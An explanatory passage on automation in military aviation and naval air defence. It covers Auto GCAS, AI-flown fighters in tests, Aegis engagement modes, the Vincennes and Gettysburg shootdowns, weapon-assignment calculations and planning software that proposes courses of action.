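### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may lose track of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target, or pass out when a tight turn drains blood from the brain. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. Warnings help only a pilot who is conscious, understands them and steers the right way. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

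Auto GCAS does not learn from data. It repeats a calculation that engineers have written out in advance:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude and predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape now.
2. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in a stored digital map. The FAA VAIL project, which documents a version for civil aircraft, draws a circle around each predicted point and uses the highest ground inside it. The circle is wider when the aircraft's position is less certain.
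3. It adds a vertical buffer for errors in the position, the map and the predicted path, and for height lost while the computers work.
4. If the path clears the ground, the system does nothing and repeats the calculation.
5. If the path touches the ground profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The Air Force Reserve Command describes the roll as abrupt. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot has control again.

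Some simple mechanics show why the system predicts a path instead of reacting to a fixed height. If an aircraft pulls out of a dive at constant speed, the height it loses in the pull-up is

h = (v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the pull in multiples of gravity and γ is the dive angle. At 250 m/s and 5 g, an aircraft in a 30° dive loses about 210 m and one in a 60° dive about 750 m. If it needs a second to roll upright first, the totals are about 335 m and 970 m. A system that always acted at 1,000 m would be just in time for the steep dive. In the shallow one, it would act eight seconds before impact, when waiting another five seconds would still be safe. A pilot firing at a ground target might need those five seconds.

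Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three rules behind the design in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch off a system that gets in their way, and it saves nobody while it is off. A system that could prevent 98% of collisions but was off on half of all flights would prevent about 49%, fewer than one that could prevent only 80% but stayed on.

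The developers of Auto GCAS measured what pilots would tolerate. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The results gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop considering a recovery premature and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. The system has to act within that time. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move towards each other as the recovery approaches. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms.

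The buffers work against this goal. If the position estimate gets worse, the circles on the map widen and take in higher ground, so the system acts earlier and interrupts more often. An aircraft that climbs poorly has a similar problem because it must start its escape sooner. A design that suits an F-16 may therefore not suit another aircraft. When the US Navy and Marine Corps tested their own version on older F/A-18 fighters, 16 of the 64 flights focused on unwanted warnings and recoveries, according to The Defense Post.

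### Saves, trust and failures

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer's count is slightly higher, with the head of Lockheed Martin Israel citing at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) also counts three F-22s. The first two counts include more pilots than aircraft, presumably because one aircraft was carrying both an instructor and a student.

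Nobody can rerun a flight with the system off, so whether it saved the aircraft is a matter of judgement. That judgement is usually easy because the system acts so late, especially if the pilot was unconscious, but an alert pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions is an estimate of how many past accidents the design would have prevented, not a measure of its success in service.

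Pilots took several years to trust it. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three yearly rounds of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots, starting in 2015. In the first year, trust was moderate at best, many pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. Stories of saves then spread, helped by a video of one involving a student. Pilots also practised the manoeuvre by triggering it with a button. By the third year, trust was "very high and universal". Survey responses fell from 142 to 77, so the last round may have missed some sceptics, but the change in practice is hard to dispute because the system became part of the training curriculum.

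High trust is also risky, because a pilot who expects a rescue may fly lower and harder than before. Lyons and colleagues worried that the arrowheads could encourage this by showing pilots exactly how much room they had left.

Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared during a night flight after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes the pressure on the United States to supply it sooner. But in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te says the system gets its data from that same computer and would not have worked either. An incident a month earlier was a better argument for buying it. Another Taiwanese F-16V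 pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him.

Engineers have disagreed about whether a pilot should be able to override an automatic recovery. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the ability to intervene as part of doing no harm. On an earlier F-16 test program, engineers let pilots override at any time because pilots insisted on the final say. They changed their minds when tests showed that even a slight override could defeat the recovery, according to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*. A disoriented pilot may confidently push the stick the wrong way, but if the map or position is wrong, the pilot may be the only one who can see the problem. Defence Blog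 reports that the system in service has an override.

In October 2024, a US Navy EA-18G Growler, an electronic-warfare jet, crashed into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. The Navy is now set to make the same trade-off by installing Auto GCAS on its Growlers and the closely related Super Hornets (Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

### Software that flies the fight

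Auto GCAS performs a single manoeuvre, but a dogfight requires a long series of them, each depending on what the opponent has just done, so developers cannot program them all in advance. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program therefore used learned models. Developers had the software fly huge numbers of simulated fights, rewarded it for good positions and hits, and adjusted it after each round. In August 2020, Heron Systems' software beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The contest favoured the software, which received the opponent's exact position at all times and often won with head-on gun attacks that the rules for real training flights forbid because of the risk of collision.

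The program then moved to the X-62A, which can imitate the handling of other aircraft. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* explains that the aircraft is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers turn the pilot's stick movements into electronic commands for the control surfaces. During designated parts of a test, the AI issues those commands and sets the engine thrust, only within structural and aerodynamic limits.

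In 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* reports that the Air Force judged the AI's performance about even with the human pilot's. The team learned to update the software very quickly, but each new version needs the same checking as a retrained RACER model.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, ready to switch the AI off, and the Air Force said they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but they might not have been able to catch every error. In some passes, the two jets flew nose to nose within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot would have hardly any time to notice a wrong turn at that range and switch the AI off. The limits that engineers programmed and the minimum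 distances that the crews agreed on probably protected them more than the switch did.

Later tests gave the AI other tasks. In late 2025, the X-62A took evasive action without pilot input after a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, according to Defense One (2026). In August 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown 27 intercepts over eight flights against a crewed T-38 jet. *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (Bailey, 2026) notes that the agent used targeting information from an operational sensor. A real sensor can lose a target or report it in the wrong place, which the 2020 simulator never did. But the T-38 is a trainer, so the flights are better evidence that the AI can reach a target than that it would survive a fight.

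In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced the first test flights of Centaur, an AI pilot developed by the German company Helsing. Some of the flights were against crewed fighters. SlashGear reports that Saab loaded the software directly onto the Gripen E, a fighter already in production, instead of an experimental aircraft. A safety pilot remained in the cockpit. The flights suggest that installing such software on a front-line fighter may be easier than proving when it is safe to use.

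### Uncrewed aircraft alongside fighters

In an exercise the US Air Force described in July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, uncrewed jets with no safety pilot aboard. Hodges (2025) calls the Valkyries "semi-autonomous" in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is developing jets of this type for regular service, and its first two prototypes first flew in August and October 2025.

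In October 2019, a Valkyrie aircraft was damaged after its third flight when it came down by parachute in a high wind and its landing cushion malfunctioned. Ordinary faults like this will still occur however good the combat software is.

A pilot in charge of drones has the same problem as a dispatcher with several ground robots, and must also fly a fighter. One unreliable machine can lower people's trust in the reliable machines around it, which psychologists call the "pull-down effect". PsyPost describes a study of this effect among fighter pilots working with drones. The researchers gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, hoping the pilots would judge each one separately, but found no significant benefit. A pilot who has seen one drone miss a turn may therefore waste time checking another that is working perfectly. One of the researchers said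 the result needs repeating elsewhere.

Air forces can let software fly an aircraft while requiring a pilot to approve each shot, just as designers can lock the gun on a self-driving ground robot. But movement and firing are less separate in the air, because the software's choice of approach angle and speed largely determines which targets come within range and how many seconds the pilot has to judge them.

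### What the pilot can know, veto and answer for

| Design | What the pilot can know | What the pilot can veto | What the pilot can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate and its helicopter successor | The advice and, in the helicopter, the software's guess at the crew's task | Any recommendation; a display change after it happens | Following or ignoring the advice |
| Auto GCAS | How close a recovery is, from the arrowheads | The system as a whole, before or during flight; a recovery, if awake and oriented | Switching it off, or flying more dangerously because it is on |
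| AI flying the X-62A or Gripen E | The aircraft's movements, but rarely the reason for the next one | The AI's control, if there is time | Starting the AI and supervising it |
| Uncrewed companion | Whatever its data link reports | Its current task, while the link works | The task and limits given to it |

Pilots have the most power to overrule an aid when it only advises them, but they can overrule only the decisions they can see. A pilot can reject a bad route on the screen, but if the software leaves a friendly aircraft off the map, the pilot cannot correct the omission without already knowing the aircraft is there.

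An unconscious pilot needs Auto GCAS most but cannot veto it, so the real consent comes before take-off, when the pilot leaves the system on. F-16 pilots have a good idea of what they are agreeing to, because they know the single manoeuvre, have practised it, and can look back on years of activations. A pilot who hands a dogfight over to an AI also consents largely in advance, because a second is too short for a considered veto. But that pilot has far less experience to go on and cannot rehearse every move the AI might make.

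This affects who can explain an accident. Suppose a commander orders a squadron to turn Auto GCAS off for close formation flying, and one of the pilots then hits a hill. The commander knew what the system did, and investigators can ask why the order was worth the risk. Now suppose an uncrewed jet loses its link and turns across the path of an airliner. The fighter pilot who gave the jet its task can explain that task, but probably not the turn. To explain the turn, investigators would have to question the people who trained the software, set its limits and approved its latest update, whether or not a court also makes the manufacturer pay.

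## How a warship's combat system identifies threats and assigns weapons

Investigators have had to explain two cases in which US cruisers shot down aircraft by mistake. In 1988 the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in December 2024 the Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter returning to its carrier. Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis tracks nearby aircraft and missiles, helps the crew identify them, and can propose an attack or carry one out. An Aegis crew may have only a minute to decide, unlike the headquarters staff who used the Navy's 1980s planning aids to prepare whole operations.

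### From an echo to a firing order

The radar on an Aegis cruiser steers its beams electronically, so it can search the sky while following many objects at once. Each echo gives a direction and a distance. A single echo could come from a wave or a flock of birds, so the software starts a track only after several echoes fit the motion of one object. It then predicts where the next echo should appear, compares the prediction with the real echo, and corrects its estimate of the object's speed and heading. If an aircraft turns sharply or flies close to another, the software may lose the track, merge two tracks, or give the same aircraft a second track number.

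The time the crew has to respond depends largely on how far away the radar first detects the object. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles until they cross the horizon, which is about 25 km away for a radar 15 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m. A missile travelling at 300 m/s covers that distance in 83 seconds. Suppose the ship's interceptors average 900 m/s. If the crew fires 30 seconds after detection, the interceptor meets the missile about 12 km from the ship, which leaves 40 seconds for another attempt if it misses. If the crew takes 60 seconds to fire, the interceptor meets the missile about 5 km away and only 17 seconds remain.

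Radar echoes reveal little about who is flying, so warships use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which the ship sends a query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. In 1988 the important codes were Mode II, which only military aircraft used, and Mode III, which military and civilian aircraft shared. Today's ships also have Link 16, a military data network. As Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains, each unit on the network transmits its own position and identity in a message called PPLI, without anyone having to speak.

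A valid coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the ship's own equipment may have failed to process its reply. Officers therefore also use other evidence, including airline timetables, the aircraft's radar emissions and altitude, and whether anyone answers the radio.

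The system also has to rank the tracks. The exact formulas are secret, but the basic inputs are how soon an object could reach the ship and how close it would pass. An object 40 km away that is flying straight at the ship at 250 m/s arrives in 160 seconds. One that is 20 km away, but on a course that passes 15 km to the side, may be less urgent even though it is nearer. The system cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary flight by geometry alone, because an airliner whose route crosses the ship's position and a fighter returning to the carrier next to it are also inbound.

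### From manual to automatic

Aegis can leave the remaining steps to the crew or do them itself. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018).

| Setting | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays tracks and supports the engagement | Directs the engagement of each track |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares an engagement for tracks that meet preset conditions | Makes the final decision to fire |
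| Auto SM | Automates more of the preparation | Must still take an action before a missile launches |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the preset conditions | Can stop an engagement |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop.

The crew sets the conditions in advance as if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. One might cover any unidentified object flying towards the ship below 100 m and faster than 250 m/s. That rule would cover many sea-skimming missiles and exclude an airliner at cruising height, but it would also cover a friendly jet flying low and fast with a failed transponder. Under Auto-Special, the captain may therefore make the most important decision hours before the missile appears, when the crew is writing the rule.

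Auto-Special makes the most sense against a low-flying missile that leaves no time for discussion. It had no reported part in either accident. Both captains decided to fire, so these failures happened with a human in the loop, as did several steps of the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003.

### The weapon assignment problem

When several threats approach at once, someone has to divide a limited number of interceptors among them. Operations researchers call this the weapon assignment problem. Aegis's own method is not public, but the textbook version is to minimise

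Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value of threat j (the damage it would do if it got through), pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys threat j, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i assigned to it. The product is the probability that every weapon sent at the threat misses. Multiplying it by V gives the expected damage from that threat, and the sum adds up all the threats. The assignments have to be whole numbers and cannot exceed the weapons available.

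Suppose that two threats are worth 10 and 4, and the ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill.

| Interceptors at the larger threat | Interceptors at the smaller threat | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

The best choice is to send two interceptors at the larger threat and one at the smaller. Against the larger threat, the first interceptor prevents 7 units of expected damage, the second 2.1 and the third only 0.63. Sending the third at the smaller threat instead prevents 2.8.

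A person could work this out on paper, but the number of options grows quickly. With 20 threats and 40 interceptors that all differ in range and performance, there are 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵², ways to assign every interceptor. Software cannot check them all, so it uses shortcuts that usually find a good answer.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If a jammer that defeats one interceptor always defeats the next one too, the second shot at the larger threat adds nothing, and the 2–1 split leaves 4.2 expected damage, the same as the 1–2 split. If the crew has time to fire one interceptor at each threat and see what survives before using the third, expected damage falls to about 1.5. The crew can lose this option by waiting too long or by firing all three interceptors immediately.

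If the object worth 10 is an airliner that someone has mislabelled as an attacking fighter, the calculation still assigns two interceptors to the airliner, with a 91% chance of destroying it, and leaves only one for the real threat. A faster or more accurate optimiser would not correct this. With the right label, the airliner's threat value would be zero, and all three interceptors would go to the other object.

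The textbook formula leaves out the harm of destroying the wrong object. A simple way to include it is to let q be the probability that the object is hostile and C the harm of destroying it if it is not. If we ignore the cost of the missile, firing is worthwhile only if qV is greater than (1 − q)C, or equivalently if q is greater than C/(V + C). If V is 10 and C is 40, the officer should be more than 80% sure that the object is hostile before firing. But a screen that just labels the object "hostile" does not show the officer q, or whether the label is based on ten consistent signs or one brief transponder reply.

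### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas on a roughly half-hour flight to Dubai and headed towards the ship. The Vincennes fired two missiles, destroying the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff and killing all 290 people on board.

The captain, Will Rogers, had reasons to expect an attack. Bandar Abbas was a military as well as a civilian airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault around the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable, and nobody aboard answered the ship's warnings. These details come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran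 Air Flight* (1988), which combines Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry with a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Crowe had also given the first public account of the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that account with Fogarty's findings. The fact-checking site Snopes describes what the consoles showed about the transponder.

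| | What the crew or the first official account reported | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode II, a military code | Mode III, the shared code |
| Altitude | 7,000–9,000 feet and diving | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor, 3–4 miles from its centre line |

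The Mode II report probably came from a different aircraft. To query the airliner, the operator had placed an IFF range gate over the airfield at Bandar Abbas. The gate limits the distance from which the system accepts replies. The operator had to move it by hand, so it did not follow the airliner after takeoff. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day may have carried a reply from a military aircraft at or near the airfield. Intelligence had linked the code in that reply to Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat information center disputed the label.

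The altitude error is harder to explain. According to Crowe's review, the captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed track data to the officers, then reported that it was descending. Three others also believed this, though perhaps not independently. The order to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The sequence is uncertain, because the coordinator remembered giving the last report when the airliner was nine miles away, as the missiles launched. At the closing speed Crowe gives, five to six miles a minute, the airliner would have needed about a minute to get from 15 miles to nine.

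Fogarty's team offered a psychological explanation called scenario fulfillment. Once the sailors believed that an F-14 was attacking, they may have unconsciously distorted new data to fit the attack they expected, in which the aircraft would descend rather than climb. The team also blamed stress and fixation on the task. The explanation is plausible but hard to test afterwards, because investigators inferred what the sailors had been thinking from the mistakes they were trying to explain.

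Some later analysts have suggested a more technical cause. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers. The system kept one and then reused the other for a US Navy aircraft that was descending far away. A sailor who typed in the old number would have correctly read the altitude of the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner's. Both explanations may be partly right, since someone who expects an aircraft to dive has little reason to check a reading that shows it descending.

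Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings blamed the operators instead of Aegis. Crowe agreed that the system had performed as designed and had collected accurate data. He also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. But he recommended considerable changes to its displays. After visiting a mock-up, he thought that officers should not have to look back and forth between screens for vital information, and that the large display might show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. At the time, a sailor had to work this out by comparing altitude readings.

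"Performed as designed" means that the system met its specification (verification), but not that the design suited its use (validation). Crowe's recommendations suggest that the design did not suit a captain who had less than five minutes to decide and was also fighting a gun battle on the surface. The sensors had accurately measured the aircraft's climb, but the captain had heard that it was diving, so the measurement was of little use to him.

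Crowe argued that neither error was critical. Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. An attacker could also have used the civilian code as a disguise. If Crowe was right, the default label was at least as dangerous as the mistaken one, and fixing the range gate would not have saved the airliner, because the ship was prepared to fire on any silent aircraft that kept approaching. His argument is weakest on altitude. He accepted that the report of a descent could have confirmed a decision Rogers was already forming, and nobody can know what Rogers would have done if he had heard "climbing" instead.

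The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings was weaker evidence of hostility than the crew supposed. Snopes reports that the Vincennes called four times on the military emergency frequency and three times on the civilian one, but not on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilots were most likely to be using. Crowe considered the airliner's failure to monitor the emergency channel negligent. For identification, though, the reason for the silence matters more than who was at fault, because a pilot talking to a control tower may be as silent on the emergency channel as an attacker.

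Accounts also differ on why the ship was in that position. Crowe held Iran principally responsible because Iranian boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an association that collects American diplomats' recollections, places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, pursuing gunboats. Iran's government called the shootdown reckless and illegal. According to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, some analysts blamed an overly aggressive captain, while others blamed wider problems and poor communication aboard.

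The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported, when the Pentagon released the findings, that nobody aboard the warship faced disciplinary action. The inquiry had led to one formal administrative censure, but the Department of Defense ordered its withdrawal. Crowe reasoned that a captain in combat cannot check every piece of data and has to rely on the team. The Pentagon planned psychological tests for Aegis operators.

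Under a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The Black Vault, which publishes declassified records, gives this as $213,103.45 per passenger. That figure divides the total by all 290 people on board, so the average per Iranian victim was somewhat higher.

### The Gettysburg and the returning fighters

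Thirty-six years later, the cruiser Gettysburg was running air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Texas Standard describes its Aegis system as the latest version. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets.

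The crew of the first jet had watched the launch and assumed the target was a drone. They ejected after the missile turned towards them, just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which drew on the Navy's investigation, reports that the Gettysburg had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

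The problems began well before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the strike group had planned ten days of joint training at sea but cut it to two because there were too few tankers to refuel the ships. The Gettysburg spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. Its crew took no part in planning the strike, and members of its combat information center did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

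The cruiser's identification equipment was also unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists out-of-date IFF data, missing replies from the newer encrypted mode, and replies the software failed to match with the shared radar picture. Link 16 had repeatedly dropped out, including for about three hours that evening. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser while the jets were returning, the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before it fired. A radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

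The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over when the watch changed did not know about the IFF malfunction. The returning fighters appeared on their screens as unknown, although other data should have shown that they were friendly. Observers on the cruiser also believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The team concluded that the unknown objects were anti-ship cruise missiles.

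An example with invented numbers shows why it was important to know about the fault. Suppose that 20 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile are approaching, and that working IFF identifies 95% of friends. On average, one friend and the missile will remain unknown, so an unknown object has about a 50% chance of being hostile. If IFF has failed completely, all 21 objects are unknown and the chance is about 5%. The label on the screen is the same in both cases, so a crew that didn't know IFF had failed would overestimate the chance that an unknown object is hostile about tenfold.

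Investigators described the Gettysburg crew's assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working as "expectation and false belief". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* likewise reports that people relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias in response to a missing signal instead of a visible one. The Vincennes crew had accurate data and misreported some of it, whereas the Gettysburg crew did not realise they were missing important data.

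At 11.25 p.m. GMT, the strike group's lawyer noticed that an object others had identified as a missile was marked with blue symbols, the colour for friendly forces. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who supervised the strike group's operations, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute, so the order would have had to come very quickly to stop the second. Investigators nevertheless found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the cruiser from firing on the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

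Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary of the investigation, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or software. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the malfunctions. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem in the Gettysburg case affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Human failures did contribute, but the public summary understates the role of the equipment.

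The investigation laid most of the blame on the captain, Justin Hodges, and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In 1988 Crowe had accepted a captain's reliance on the combat team as unavoidable. The later investigators expected more of Hodges, holding that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in the ship's equipment and crew. They also held that other people could have prevented the shootdown. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the group had built up.

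It remains unclear what consequences anyone faced. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. The Washington Times says this came at the end of a standard two-year tour and that the published report does not give a reason. The Navy says it took "accountability actions" but blacked out the names and any punishments. Such discipline is separate from command responsibility. Some of the aircrew had already complained that nobody seemed to be accountable or working to prevent a repeat. Their accounts of the ejection reached social media before the Navy published its own.

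### Fixed rules and learned models

The known parts of Aegis that mattered in these accidents run on fixed rules. Engineers wrote the equations that join echoes into tracks and the software that matches IFF replies with aircraft. Crews set the if-then conditions for automatic firing. A weapon assignment formula is also a fixed calculation, though some of its inputs, such as the chance of a kill, come from tests and simulations. Much of the current software is secret, so parts of the radar processing may use learned models, but the published accounts of the Gettysburg inquiry do not mention any.

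Learned models are in service elsewhere, such as in software that picks out vehicles in satellite images for analysts ashore. The Navy has been working on them as decision aids for use at sea. In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) argued that war now often moves faster than people can make good decisions, and that AI could get them the right information in time. Both are retired Navy captains, and Galdorisi worked at a Navy laboratory that was helping to develop such aids.

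The Vincennes case supports their diagnosis better than their remedy. The captain needed the right information sooner, but an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing would have given it to him, and a few lines of ordinary code can produce that arrow by comparing two altitudes.

A learned model might have been more useful on the Gettysburg. Even without IFF, it could have compared the unknown objects' speed, height and path with those of thousands of earlier carrier landings, and warned that they looked like returning fighters. But developers have far fewer recordings of real missile attacks to train it on, and an enemy could imitate the pattern by sending a missile in behind the returning aircraft. A model that had learned to treat missing IFF replies as a sign of an enemy could also have made the mistake worse if it had no input showing that the equipment was broken.

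An advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can read the code, find the faulty step and change it on every ship, but they first have to know that something is wrong. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the recent fighting, and the Navy described discovering the fleet-wide IFF problem in connection with the Gettysburg case.

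## How planning software proposes courses of action

The weapon assignment formula starts from lists of threats and interceptors, but a headquarters planning an operation has to draw up its own lists. Staff officers work out what the commander wants, which forces are available and which courses of action deserve study, and compare a few in detail. Planning software does part of this work and displays a shortlist. The commander can question any plan shown, but may never learn that the shortlist omits a better one.

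### From an aim to a shortlist

Suppose that a garrison on an island needs supplies within two days, and an enemy missile battery covers the direct sea route. Planning software typically handles such a problem in five steps:

1. Staff enter the aim, for example "deliver the cargo within 48 hours and protect our ships". The commander also wants to avoid a wider war, but nobody types this in because everyone at headquarters takes it for granted.
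2. Staff and databases supply the forces and limits, such as ships, fuel, weapon ranges and rules of engagement. Some of this comes from other software, such as the Maven Smart System. An allied cargo plane that is missing from the database cannot appear in any plan.
3. The software combines these into options. Four routes, ten departure times, six escorts and five ways of dealing with the battery already make 1,200 plans. Real problems have far more, so programmers write rules that discard unpromising plans early. A rule against keeping the ship in port on the first day would also discard a plan to wait for fog.
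4. The software simulates the remaining plans or applies a formula, and gives each plan a score.
5. It displays the few plans with the highest scores.

CADET, a brigade battle-planning program that the US Army and DARPA funded from 1996, combined the third and fourth steps. An officer entered the units on both sides, a map and the plan's main activities. The program broke each activity into smaller tasks and assigned them units, routes and times. It also estimated losses and fuel use, applied rules to predict how the enemy would react to a task, and added a response to that reaction. The officer had already chosen the broad idea of the plan, so the program mostly worked out the details.

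A simple scoring formula is a weighted sum:

S = Σₖ wₖsₖ

where sₖ is the plan's score on criterion k and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. The table applies it to three plans for the island, with invented scores out of 100.

| Plan | Delivery on time | Safety of own forces | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Avoiding a wider war | Total with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |
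|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the battery, then sail directly | 95 | 60 | 84.5 | 20 | 65.5 |
| Sail the long way round | 50 | 95 | 63.5 | 90 | 71 |
| Fly in the most urgent supplies | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | 80 | 76 |

The strike leads by ten points in the first total but comes last in the second. A commander who saw only the first total would probably conclude from that lead that the choice was clear.

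Planning software can also leave good plans off its final shortlist, even if it scores every plan correctly. If a strike has 200 variants that differ only in take-off time or escort, the top three plans may all be versions of that strike. Designers can avoid this by showing the best plan of each kind, but somebody has to decide what counts as a different kind.

Simulating a plan also requires a guess about how the enemy will respond. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the US Air Force intends to use the same course-of-action tools for both sides. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said that adversaries may think differently from Americans and that the service doesn't really know how to represent the fog of war (the confusion of real combat), even for its own side. If one program plans for both sides, the simulated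 enemy will tend to make the moves the program favours, and a plan may score well only against that opponent.

### The Navy's planning aids of the 1980s

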